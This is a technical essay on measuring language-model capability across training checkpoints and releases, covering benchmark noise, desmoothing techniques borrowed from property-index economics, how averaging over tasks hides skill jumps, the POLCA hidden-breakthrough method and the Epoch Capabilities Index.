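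The two kinds of average can still give similar values. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tracked seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run but fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next in eight of nine task categories, and larger models were not reliably more stable. The models' answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong late into training.

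They showed mathematically why averaging weights should help. If neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, the score changes roughly in a straight line between them, so a merged model should score close to the average of the checkpoints it combines. The typical change between successive merged models therefore can't exceed that between the original checkpoints. In their tests, merged models did slightly better than the theory predicts. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the overall score over the last fifth of training was 0.477 without merging and 0.483 in one of the merged versions, while the standard deviation between checkpoints fell from 0.006 to 0.004.

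The straight-line assumption is reasonable for fluctuations of that size, but much less so for a fall from 81% to zero. Wen and colleagues merged the weights of five checkpoints along OLMo3-32B's swings and found that this reduced the swings without removing them. Capability across a series of merged models therefore follows its own path, which can still contain jumps. The series is also a poor record of the original run, because each merged model contains weights from earlier checkpoints.

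Nishida and colleagues also tested ensembles, which keep the original checkpoints and combine their answers to each multiple-choice question by vote. Voting can hide a collapse more thoroughly than averaging. If four checkpoints answer the same 81% of questions correctly and the fifth gets everything wrong, the four outvote it on those questions and the ensemble scores at least 81%. Their derivation assumes that an ensemble scores the average of its members, which would be 64.8% here, so it doesn't hold when one member fails this badly.

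### Noise and false jumps

Infrequent tests and averages make a model look steadier than it was. Small tests have the opposite effect, because chance alone can move the score by several points. *ZGCM-1* used subsets of most benchmarks to save time. The table gives the resulting standard errors at an accuracy of 50%, where sampling noise is greatest. The last column assumes each checkpoint is tested on its own random sample of questions.

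| Questions per test | Benchmarks | Effect of one question, in points | Standard error of a score, in points | Standard error of a difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,425 | MMLU (general knowledge) | 0.07 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 1,004 | HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 200 | Largest of the remaining subsets | 0.5 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 50 | GSM-Symbolic and Minerva Math (mathematics), OpenBookQA (science) | 2 | 7.1 | 10.0 |

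On a 50-question benchmark, a model whose true accuracy stays at 50% would still show a rise or fall of at least 10 points between two checkpoints about a third of the time, because 10 points is one standard error of the difference. Requiring a change of 20 points, or two standard errors, would still let some false jumps through. About 4.6% of neighbouring pairs would change by at least that much by chance, so a run of 54 checkpoints, which has 53 such pairs, would show two or three false jumps per benchmark. Testing more often adds more pairs and therefore more false jumps.

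These figures somewhat overstate the noise in *ZGCM-1*, which gave every checkpoint the same questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, from prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers. If the 50 questions are easy, they are easy for every checkpoint, so much of the data noise cancels when a tester compares two checkpoints. Suppose a fifth of the questions change between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next, equally in both directions. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.2/50), or 6.3 points instead of 10. The same paper found that prediction noise is typically larger than data noise, so much of the noise remains even with a fixed set of questions.

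A fixed evaluation set can also make a curve look more reliable than it is. Prediction noise makes the curve wobble, but data noise shifts the whole curve up or down, so it can't be seen in the curve's shape.

*ZGCM-1* reports that the average GSM-Symbolic score rose by 14.8 points, from 49.2% to 64%, between the window around 2.5 trillion tokens and the last one. If the five tests in each window gave independent results, the standard error of that gain would be about 4.4 points and the gain would be convincing, but the standard error could approach 10 if neighbouring checkpoints gave nearly the same answers, because five tests would then provide little more information than one. MMLU rose by only 2.58 points over the same stretch, but the evidence for this gain is stronger than its size suggests because each test had 1,425 questions.

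Noise also affects measured changes differently from smoothing. Let s² be the sampling variance of one score. If the errors are independent, the measured change between two tests has variance mσ² + 2s², because each score adds its own error. For the random walk with a standard deviation of 10 points between tests, using 50 questions at around 50% accuracy adds 100 to the true variance of 100, so measured volatility is 14.1 points instead of 10. Consecutive changes have a correlation of −0.25, because a lucky score makes one change too large and the next too small. Appraisal smoothing lowers volatility and makes the correlation positive, so a correction designed for appraisals would be wrong for noisy test scores.

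Noise can also distort comparisons between models. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared warmed-up models with otherwise identical ones that had no warm-up. For one model with 500 million parameters, the warm-up appeared to raise the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at step 10,000. Averaged over six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000, the effect was −0.28 points, and the warmed-up model was ahead at only two of the six. A reader who saw only the last checkpoint would have concluded that the warm-up clearly helped. These figures are gaps between two runs, not changes over time.

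How far a single-checkpoint estimate can be trusted depends heavily on the benchmark. Across 12 combinations of model size and training text, the single-checkpoint and averaged estimates for BLiMP had opposite signs in six and differed by 1.5 points on average. For the mean of ten other benchmarks, the two estimates never had opposite signs and differed by 0.54 points on average.

BLiMP has 67,000 sentence pairs, so too few questions can't explain the swings in its scores. At a score of 80%, sampling that many independent pairs gives a standard error of less than 0.2 points. The 7-point fall at 42 billion tokens was therefore almost certainly a real change in the model. The 2.93-point advantage at step 10,000 may also have been real for that checkpoint, but it was misleading as evidence about the warm-up in general. Adding questions to a test reduces sampling noise without averaging across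 checkpoints. With about 1,250 questions, the standard error of a difference between two scores is 2 points at 50% accuracy. But if the model itself keeps changing, a larger test only measures each fluctuation more precisely.

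## Desmoothing and whether it works on capability scores

Desmoothing means assuming a smoothing rule and running it backwards to estimate the true series. Property investors use it to estimate roughly how risky buildings are. It has little use for capability scores, because a test of a single checkpoint contains no smoothing to remove. Applying it anyway can create jumps that never happened. The exception is a published average of scores calculated with a known formula.

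### Running Geltner's rule backwards

Solving Geltner's rule, Rₜ = αRₜ₋₁ + (1 − α)rₜ, for the true return gives

rₜ = (Rₜ − αRₜ₋₁)/(1 − α)

With α = 0.6, a 20-point jump in the market appears in the index as successive rises of 8, 4.8, 2.9 and so on. The formula converts the first rise to (8 − 0)/0.4 = 20 and the second to (4.8 − 0.6 × 8)/0.4 = 0. All later rises also become zero, so the formula recovers the full jump in the period when it happened.

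This works only if the analyst uses the right α. The table shows the formula's output for the same index when the analyst assumes other values.

| Assumed α | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (too low) | 13.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 (too high) | 40 | −8 | −4.8 | −2.9 |

Setting α too low leaves some of the smoothing in place, while setting it too high doubles the jump, which is then followed by a series of falls that never happened. The returns in every row eventually add up to 20, so checking the long-run total would not reveal a wrong α.

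### Estimating the smoothing weight

Estimating α from an index requires an assumption about the true returns. The simplest is that they are uncorrelated over time, in which case α is the correlation between consecutive reported returns. The hedge fund model of Getmansky and colleagues needs a similar assumption. Couts, Gonçalves and Rossi (2024) explain in *Unsmoothing Returns of Illiquid Funds* that the analyst fits the weights θ to the reported returns, treats whatever the fit can't predict as news, and adds back the average return.

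Property may not satisfy this assumption. Sales are slow and expensive, so prices could drift in one direction for some time even if appraisers did no smoothing. Many models therefore treat each true return as a share φ of the previous one plus a random shock. Lizieri and colleagues showed that this makes α and φ interchangeable, because persistence in the market and smoothing by appraisers have the same combined effect in either order. In quarterly British data, α = 0.92 with φ = 0.13 fitted exactly as well as α = 0.13 with φ = 0.92.

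These two readings of the same index imply very different levels of risk. Under Geltner's rule, the ratio of true to reported variance is (1 + α² − 2αρ)/(1 − α)², where ρ is the correlation between neighbouring reported returns, here 0.813. True volatility would be 7.4 times the reported figure at α = 0.92, but only 3% higher than reported at α = 0.13.

Lizieri and colleagues reported that adding a constant to the true returns makes the two fits distinguishable. But they left the constant at −1.35 when they swapped α and φ. Rescaling it to −0.10 makes the fits identical again, so we still can't tell from the index alone which one is right.

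Analysts therefore use outside information. *Robust Desmoothed Real Estate Returns* (Delfim and Hoesli, 2020) describes studies that assume property's volatility is half that of shares, or the average of the volatilities of shares and bonds. Analysts can also judge how long appraisals take to catch up with the market. The average delay under Geltner's rule is α/(1 − α) periods, so a one-year delay means an α of 0.5 in annual data and 0.8 in quarterly data.

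### Refinements for crises, extreme values and groups of funds

A single α and φ may not describe both calm markets and crashes. Lizieri and colleagues used one rule for true returns when an outside indicator was above a threshold and another when it was below. Their best indicator was the previous quarter's return on British shares. When that return was above −1.5%, which was 76% of the time, true property returns had a persistence of 0.31. When it was lower, persistence was 1.77, so a fall in one quarter tended to lead to a larger fall in the next.

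They showed that if the market really switches like this, a linear model with one persistence for all periods understates the true variance. The variance depends on the square of persistence, which gives the rare crisis periods extra weight. With the estimates above, average persistence is 0.66 and its square is 0.44, but the average of the squares is 0.82. If we ignore the constants and assume random shocks of the same size, the switching market is about 80% more volatile than a linear one with the average persistence.

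The switching model's squared errors were 42% lower than the linear model's (179.91 against 309.53). This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the switching model has six adjustable numbers and the linear one has three. Lizieri and colleagues also tried eight indicators, and measured the fit on the same 22 years of data they had used for estimation. The estimate of α ranged from 0.08 to 0.93 across the eight indicators.

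On the same data, the linear model greatly overestimated volatility. With α estimated at 0.94, the formula divided by 0.06 and gave a quarterly volatility of 34.1%, compared with a reported 3.25%. One quarter had a log return of −177%, equivalent to losing 83% of the investment. A version in which both the market and the appraisers could switch gave a more believable volatility of 7.95%.

In that version, British appraisers' α rose from 0.72 to 0.96 when shares had fallen by more than about 13% in a quarter. Delfim and Hoesli fitted the same kind of model to American data and found almost the same threshold, but α dropped from 0.87 to 0.45. Perhaps appraisers in the two countries react differently to a crash. The model may also be unable to measure α well in these periods, which make up less than a tenth of the British data.

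Delfim and Hoesli's filter for extreme values compares each desmoothed return with a running average and a running measure of spread. If the return lies z spreads from the average, the filter keeps a share (1 − (z/c)²)² of the gap, where c is 5 for gains and 6.25 for losses. A gain one spread above the average keeps 92% of its gap, and a gain three spreads above keeps 41%. The filter replaces gains five or more spreads above the average with the average itself.

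For American property from 1984 to 2018, quarterly volatility was 2.07% in the appraisals and 4.32% in an index based on sale prices, which was used to check the desmoothed results. The linear and switching models both gave more than 8%, and adding the filter lowered this to 5.09% and 4.52% respectively. A portfolio model put 73.2% of investors' money into property when it used the appraised figures, 21.2% when it used figures desmoothed without the filter, and 38.2% when it used sale prices.

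The filter achieved this partly by giving the last quarter of 2008, during the financial crisis, a weight of about zero in the linear series, which replaced that quarter's return with something close to the running average. This may be acceptable to an investor who wants a realistic volatility figure, but it would make the filter unsuitable for finding jumps, because it treats a sufficiently large and sudden change as an error.

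Couts and colleagues corrected the returns of 66 American private property funds one at a time. In the typical fund, this removed nearly all the correlation between one quarter's return and the next, but in the average of the corrected returns that correlation was still 0.46. They attribute this to funds absorbing news about the whole market at a different speed from news about their own buildings.

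Their three-step method treats the two kinds of news separately. The analyst predicts each fund's return from past returns of the fund and the group, averages the prediction errors across funds, and rescales the average to get the group's true return. The analyst then removes the group's share from each fund's error and rescales the rest to get the fund's own part. Adding the two parts gives the fund's true return.

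This cut the remaining correlation in the average from 0.46 to −0.02. The funds' average beta, which measures how strongly their returns move with those of listed property companies, rose from 0.07 in the reported figures to 0.22 after ordinary desmoothing and 0.34 after the three steps. Volatility was nearly the same under both corrections, at 25.3% and 24.1% a year, despite the difference in beta, so two methods can produce similar volatility without recovering the same returns.

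### How much the answer depends on the analyst

Key and Marcato's estimates varied widely with these choices. For 1981 to 2005, the annual British index had a volatility of 8.4%, and their corrected figures ranged from 7.5% to 24.2%. Even the simplest method gave 12.0%, 13.2% or 21.1%, depending on how the analyst chose α. Key and Marcato still preferred that method because the more elaborate ones needed more judgement and were more likely to produce extreme results.

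A method can also give different answers for slightly different periods. In *Unstable Unsmoothing*, Gohs, Frömel and Sebastian (2022) applied a range of corrections to more than 40 years of American data and found that most were unstable. They used windows of about 31 years, moved forward one quarter at a time, so neighbouring windows shared almost all their data. Depending on the window, the simplest annual correction multiplied reported volatility by between 1.59 and 4.21, and the linear version of Lizieri and colleagues' quarterly model multiplied it by between 3.80 and 13.23.

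Most windows gave results near the bottom of these ranges, with medians of 1.64 and 4.03, so a few windows with extreme values made the ranges wide. Some methods were much steadier. One kept the multiplier between 1.16 and 1.22, but its users choose α in advance, which makes the result stable whether or not the choice is right. Gohs and colleagues concluded that investors would do better with indices based on sale prices, and that even a rule of thumb such as half the volatility of shares was not unreasonable.

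Under the variance formula above, small differences in α can greatly change the corrected volatility. For an index whose neighbouring returns have a correlation of 0.8, an assumed α of 0.5 multiplies reported volatility by 1.3, an α of 0.8 by 3.0 and an α of 0.9 by 6.1. Gohs (2025), in *The Choice of Unsmoothing Coefficients for Real Estate Appreciation Indices*, traced this effect in the American index, argued that economists can hardly hope to recover past market values, and recommended a range of plausible volatilities instead of a single estimate. Frei (2024), in *Unsmoothing smoothed return series for risk management and asset allocation*, warned that for heavily smoothed series the corrected volatility may be higher than the true one.

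### Why capability scores don't fit

Desmoothing works best when the smoothing rule is stable, the series is long, the true changes are uncorrelated and there is little noise. Property indices only partly meet these conditions, and capability scores usually don't meet most of them.

The main problem with desmoothing capability scores is that they normally haven't been smoothed. When a checkpoint is tested directly, α is zero and the formula returns the score unchanged. Suppose an analyst overlooks this and applies α = 0.6 to the invented model's scores of 20%, 50% and 80% at 100, 200 and 300 billion tokens. The formula for levels, (score − 0.6 × previous score)/0.4, turns the accurate scores of 50% and 80% into 95% and an impossible 125%.

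Unlike a property's value, a percentage score has an upper limit, so desmoothing can produce impossible scores above 100%. The analyst could avoid this by working in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. But a score of 0%, like the one OLMo3-32B got on its trick sums, has no finite log-odds.

Learning also tends to produce correlated changes. A score might stay at 20% for ten intervals between tests and then rise by exactly 5 points in each of the next ten. Even if every score is correct, the standard estimate of the correlation between neighbouring changes is 0.85. An analyst who mistook this correlation for smoothing would desmooth the first 5-point gain to 5/0.15, or about 33 points, and report a jump at the start of a steady climb.

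A real jump does not affect the estimate in this way. If the score rises by 30 points in one of the twenty intervals and stays constant in the others, the estimated correlation is −0.06, so the analyst would find nothing to correct. Desmoothing would therefore make a gradual gain look abrupt while leaving an abrupt gain unchanged.

Property economists could try to separate real persistence from smoothing by comparing the index with sale prices. The nearest equivalent for a model is a raw test score, and a tester who has raw scores doesn't need to desmooth them.

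Short records make α hard to estimate. Couts and colleagues required at least 36 quarters of data for each fund. With 36 observations and a true α of 0.6, the standard error of the estimate is roughly √((1 − α²)/36), or 0.13. Two standard errors either side gives a range from 0.33 to 0.87, which corresponds to a true volatility between 1.4 and 3.7 times the reported one. *ZGCM-1* reports tests of 54 checkpoints, but a developer who tests only five has four changes from which to estimate α. Uneven spacing also makes estimation harder, since there is no reason to expect an α for tests 7.5 billion tokens apart to fit tests 125 billion tokens apart.

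Then there is noise. In a large property index, independent errors in individual valuations mostly cancel out, but a benchmark with 50 questions gives much less protection. If each score has an independent error with variance s², the formula for levels produces a corrected score with error variance

s²(1 + α²)/(1 − α)²

At α = 0.6 this is 1.36/0.16, or 8.5 times s². For a 50-question test at 50% accuracy, the standard error would rise from 7.1 to 20.6 points. The tester would need 425 questions to restore the original precision.

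The effect on changes is even worse, because each corrected change depends on three scores. Its error variance is 12.25 times that of the uncorrected change. On the same 50-question test, corrected changes would have a standard deviation of 35 points even if the model's ability never changed, so noise could easily be mistaken for jumps.

No filter can restore an event that happened entirely between two tests. Without its collapse at 230 billion tokens, the invented model would still have scored 20%, 50% and 80% on the three test dates, so any formula that uses only those scores gives the same result with or without the collapse. Such a formula also cannot distinguish a sudden rise from a steady climb between the same two scores. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs a measurement from between the test dates.

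### Averages that an analyst can undo

Inversion works when the curve is a moving average of real scores and its formula is published, because the analyst then knows the weights and needs no assumption about how the model learned. For example, an exponential moving average with α = 0.8 turned a collapse from 81% to 0% into a plotted fall from 81% to 64.8%. Inverting the formula gives (64.8 − 0.8 × 81)/0.2 = 0, the actual score.

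An equally weighted average needs a different formula. When a five-test average moves forward by one test, it gains the newest score and loses the one from five tests earlier. If M is the average and s the score, then

sₜ = sₜ₋₅ + 5(Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁)

If the same collapse follows five scores of 81, the average again falls to 64.8, and the formula gives 81 + 5 × (64.8 − 81) = 0. The average stays at 64.8 at the next test, so the formula gives 81, showing that the score has recovered. The analyst needs four of the first five scores to start the calculation, because the first average gives only the total of all five.

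The multiplication of noise by 8.5 doesn't apply to these cases, because sampling noise was already in the scores before averaging and inversion only returns it to its original size. Inversion does amplify errors introduced after averaging. If a table rounds five-test averages to one decimal place, a recovered score can be off by up to half a point. If the analyst reads the averages from a chart with an error of up to half a point each, a recovered score can be off by up to 5 points. These errors also accumulate, because each recovered score depends on the one from five tests earlier.

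Desmoothing can recover individual checkpoints' scores only if the averages overlap. A single average over five checkpoints gives one equation with five unknowns, so an average of 64.8 could come from four good scores and one collapse, or from five mediocre scores. Desmoothing also can't recover these scores from the score of a model made by averaging the checkpoints' weights, because that score is not exactly the average of theirs.

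When a developer updates only some test results, an analyst can recover only some of the changes. If the developer reruns two of a model's ten tests, the analyst can use the published average to calculate the average change in those two scores, but can learn nothing about the other eight.

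## What averaging over tasks and examples hides

Suppose a model has 100 skills, and each goes from 0% to 100% in a single step at a different moment in training. The average score rises 1 point at a time. If the steps come at regular intervals, the average climbs in a straight line from 0 to 100, even though the model learned each skill abruptly.

Averaging over tasks shrinks a jump permanently, whereas appraisal smoothing only delays it. Under Geltner's rule, a 20-point jump eventually appears in full in the index. In an average of 100 current scores, a 100-point jump in one skill appears immediately, but only ever as a rise of 1 point. Desmoothing can't recover the jump, because the average contains no old information to remove and many different sets of 100 scores have the same average.

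Property indices also average over thousands of buildings, which is the right measure for an investor who owns a small share of all of them. A law firm that uses a model to check contracts depends on a few of the model's skills, so it is more like the owner of one building, who needs to know about that building in particular.

### Separate jumps and shared jumps

How much an average hides depends on whether the tasks change together. Let the change in each task's score between two tests have variance σ², and let every pair of tasks have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of n such changes consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

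σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n

If 50 tasks are uncorrelated and each has variance σ², their average has variance σ²/50, so its volatility is 14% of a single task's. If each pair of tasks has correlation ρ = 0.2, the average's variance is 0.216σ² and its volatility is 46% of a single task's. Adding more tasks barely reduces this share, because it can't fall below √ρ, or 45%. The table gives the average's volatility as a share of a single task's.

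| Number of tasks | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 53% | 74% |
| 50 | 14% | 46% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 3% | 45% | 71% |

Averaging also reduces measurement noise, which makes some jumps easier to see. Suppose noise gives the change in each task's score a standard error of 5 points, independently of the other tasks. A 30-point jump on one task is 6 standard errors for that task alone. In the average of 50 tasks, it is a rise of 0.6 points with a standard error of 5/√50, or about 0.7, which is too small to distinguish from noise. If all 50 tasks jump by 30 points, the average also rises by 30 points, or about 42 standard errors. The jump is clearer in the average than on any single task when more than √50 tasks jump together, which here means at least eight.

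Tasks may jump together because they depend on the same skill. If 60 of the 300 problems in a mathematics benchmark require one technique, a model that learns it could gain 20 percentage points at once. But a correlation between tasks doesn't prove that they jumped, since scores that change gradually together are also correlated.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out. If one skill gains 30 points while another loses 30, the average stays the same. A total collapse on one task, like OLMo3-32B's, would lower a 50-task average by only 1.6 points if the other scores held steady.

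### How rare skills produce a smooth loss curve

Neel Nanda and Tom Lieberum suggested in 2022 that a smooth loss curve could be the average of many small, sudden changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned a similar idea into a mathematical model in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. In their model, a network learns skills in indivisible units called quanta, so it either has a skill or lacks it. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and the network learns those first.

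In the model, the share of text requiring the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^(β+1), where β is a positive constant. Suppose β = 1, each piece of text requires exactly one skill, and learning a skill lowers the loss on its text by a fixed amount. The most common skill then applies to 61% of the text, the tenth to 0.6% and the hundredth to 0.006%. Learning the ten most common skills leaves 5.8% of the avoidable loss, and learning the 100 most common leaves 0.6%. The 101st skill removes only about 1% of what remains, so the overall loss curve looks smooth even though the loss on that skill's own text drops suddenly.

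Networks also learn rare skills later. If a network needs the same number of examples to learn each skill, the tenth skill takes 100 times as much text as the first, and the hundredth takes 10,000 times as much. In this example, 100 times as much text cuts the remaining loss to a tenth, which gives the kind of steady power law researchers see in real training. The early part of the curve should be less smooth, because the first skill alone removes 61% of the avoidable loss.

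The loss weights each skill by how often ordinary text requires it. Learning a skill that applies to 0.006% of the text would barely change the loss, so an evaluation based on loss could miss it, even though the skill may be important to someone.

Michaud and colleagues showed the effect in small networks that learned many separate logic puzzles, some much more common than others. The loss on individual puzzles dropped abruptly while the total loss followed a smooth power law. However, many skills that each improve gradually can also add up to a smooth curve, so smoothness alone can't show whether the individual skills improved abruptly or gradually. To find out, researchers have to separate the skills, which is hard in real text because predicting one token may require several of them.

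### Looking for hidden breakthroughs

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) introduced POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method that splits the loss by example and then by direction in weight space.

A network's weights at any moment are a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and training moves that point. Any movement is the sum of movements along perpendicular directions, just as a walk north-east combines a walk north and a walk east. For one example and one direction, POLCA estimates the change in loss between two checkpoints as

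gd + ½cd²

Here d is the distance moved in that direction, g is the slope of the example's loss in that direction, and c is the curvature, or how fast the slope changes. Adding up these changes over training gives a separate curve for each example in each direction.

Such curves can show changes that cancel out in the total. Suppose the weights move 0.1 along each of two directions, and an example's loss has a slope of −3 along the first and +2.5 along the second. Ignoring curvature, the first movement lowers the loss by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.25, so the total falls by only 0.05.

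Kangaslahti and colleagues chose directions in which the loss curved most sharply, and added new ones at regular intervals during training. They dropped directions along which the average loss rose, since these probably reflected back-and-forth movement rather than learning. For each remaining direction, they used a clustering program to group examples whose loss curves had similar shapes. An example could belong to different groups in different directions, because predicting a token may require several skills.

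The first test of POLCA used a network with 9 million parameters that learned to add two three-digit numbers. The test covered 5,000 output digits from 1,250 sums and used 50 directions calculated over 10,000 training steps. The network had to learn to add the digits in each position and to carry a 1 from the position to the right. Clustering the ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions fairly well but did not isolate carrying. In the best of these clusters, 51.4% of the digits involved a carry. This was barely better than chance, since a carry reaches the tens place in 45% of sums and the hundreds place in 49.5% if the digits are random. In the best POLCA cluster, 97.3% of the digits involved a carry.

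They also looked for "hidden breakthroughs", which they located at each curve's point of greatest acceleration. A cluster had a hidden breakthrough if this point came, on average, after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Carries in the purest cluster | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 51.4% | 0% |
| Changes in ordinary loss | 52.4% | 0% |
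| Loss split by individual weights | 79.2% | 1.9% |
| Loss split by random directions | 90.2% | 3.1% |
| POLCA | 97.3% | 35.5% |

The gap between 51.4% and 97.3% is partly due to POLCA having many more chances to produce a pure cluster, because it gives a set of clusters for each direction while ordinary loss gives just one set. Random directions had the same advantage and reached 90.2%. Kangaslahti and colleagues also chose their clustering settings to get the best results on this task. The choice of directions mattered much more for hidden breakthroughs, which appeared in 35.5% of POLCA's clusters and 3.1% of those from random directions.

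The definition of a breakthrough also sets no minimum size or speed, and even a curve that bends gently has a point of greatest acceleration. The 35.5% figure therefore shows that many curves bent most sharply late in training, but not that each one had a large or sudden drop.

The second experiment used a 40-million-parameter network trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster contained places where the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. In another direction, the loss fell for noun phrases that rename the noun before them while it rose for similar phrases in lists, or the reverse. Such opposite changes can cancel out in an average. Clusters based on ordinary loss showed breakthroughs only very early in training.

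These results are harder to check than the arithmetic ones because nobody knows in advance which skills Wikipedia text requires. The researchers refined the automatic descriptions by hand after reading the examples nearest the centre of each cluster.

POLCA has so far worked only on small models. It needs very frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute. The Wikipedia experiment used a checkpoint every 200 steps, or about 1.6 million tokens. The average spacing in *ZGCM-1* was 78 billion tokens, nearly 50,000 times as large. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that larger models would need ways of choosing directions that take less compute, and that fewer checkpoints would make the clusters harder to find.

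### Is a jump in one direction a jump in behaviour?

A jump along one direction doesn't necessarily change what the model does. A network runs with all its weights, so its behaviour depends on the combined effect of movement along every direction. In the invented example above, no test of the model would show the fall of 0.3, because the model's loss on that example fell by only 0.05.

The capability path depends on the whole model's scores. In POLCA's clusters, the ordinary loss often stayed smooth while the loss along one direction changed suddenly. If the whole model's loss on sums with carries fell gradually, the model gradually got better at carrying, even if one component of that improvement was abrupt.

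The ordinary-loss results in the arithmetic experiment support the same conclusion. Grouping digits by their actual loss curves revealed no breakthroughs after step 1,000, though sudden changes on individual digits could still have averaged out within the groups. By contrast, the sudden changes that Chang and colleagues found on individual examples were changes in the whole model's predictions.

Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest that a breakthrough marks a naturally discrete concept, which the model either knows or doesn't. A bend in one component of the loss isn't enough to show this. A more direct test would be to undo the movement along the direction for that component and see whether the model can still carry digits in addition. If it can't, the direction matters for the skill, although the skill may still have developed gradually.

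### One number for many benchmarks

Charts of AI progress over calendar time often combine whole benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, described the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope s:

score = 1/(1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

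A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. With s = 1, a model one unit better scores 73%, and one two units better scores 88%. A computer finds the values of C, D and s that best reproduce all the known scores. The 2025 version used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four-fifths of the possible model-benchmark pairs had no score. The formula determines only relative positions, so Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

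The index hides isolated jumps much as a simple average would. Suppose a model scores 50% on ten benchmarks with the same difficulty and slope, and a new version gains 30 points on one of them. If D and s stay fixed, the new version's best-fitting capability predicts 53% on all ten, so the index rises as much as it would for a 3-point gain on every benchmark. Ho and colleagues also note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would double its weight, so the size of a jump in the index depends partly on how people divide test questions into benchmarks.

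A single overall score can also hide differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, with 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for writing code would therefore choose the wrong one.

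In data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That was 0.8 points above the previous record-holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7. The difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. This is common, since half of the twelve rises in the record since September 2024 were 2 points or less. Epoch AI projected a record of about 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from 164 to 174. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, at the top of that interval.

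That newsletter also gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 169, compared with Lee's 166. Since the method estimates all models and benchmarks together, new results can change old scores. A small rise between two published versions of the index may therefore reflect a revision rather than a better model.

A high score doesn't guarantee success at a particular job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, not even the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

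Charts of the record score also leave out declines, because a record can only rise. The March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, the May version 143.0 and the June version 145.8. These differences are within the margin of error, but even a fall in May well outside that margin would not have appeared on the chart.

### Did progress accelerate in 2024?

An average should preserve a change that affects many tasks together. The arrival of reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, may be an example. When OpenAI released the first of them in September 2024, the record on the index rose from 130.0 to 136.6 in a day, a bigger increase than any of the next twelve. This jump doesn't show how quickly the ability developed inside OpenAI.

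Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the rate of progress had also changed. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each of four series and checked how well they predicted the next six months. The series were the index, a combined mathematics score, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, and the time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people.

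Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Two straight lines described those three best overall, with reasoning models starting higher than other models and improving two to three times as fast. In the September 2026 data, reasoning models gained 14 points a year on the index and the others gained 6. The two lines were 4.7 points apart in September 2024, or about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

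WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this may be because models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The other three series draw mainly on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and developers can easily train models with reinforcement learning. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up.

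Unlike a jump, an acceleration changes the slope, so its effect keeps growing and even infrequent tests should eventually detect it. The extra 8 points a year would take about four and a half months to add up to 3 points, roughly the margin of error on a recent score.

Automatic detection of accelerating progress is still unreliable. In simulations, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months when noise was moderate and all models accelerated. But when the simulated rate never changed, they falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On real data, they estimated that the rate rose by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just short of the factor of 2 they required.

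### The dispute over units

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Lewis argues that nobody can measure how large a jump or acceleration in general capability is. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but a 10-point gain at the bottom of the scale may represent more or less progress than a 10-point gain at the top. The index has the same problem, because the gaps it shows between models depend on the shape assumed for the curve linking capability to scores.

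Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on one benchmark. On the index's S-shaped curve, the two gains are equal. On a straight line, the first gain is 23 points and the second is 15, so progress seems to slow. Lewis notes that the two shapes fit Epoch AI's data about equally well, explaining 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation.

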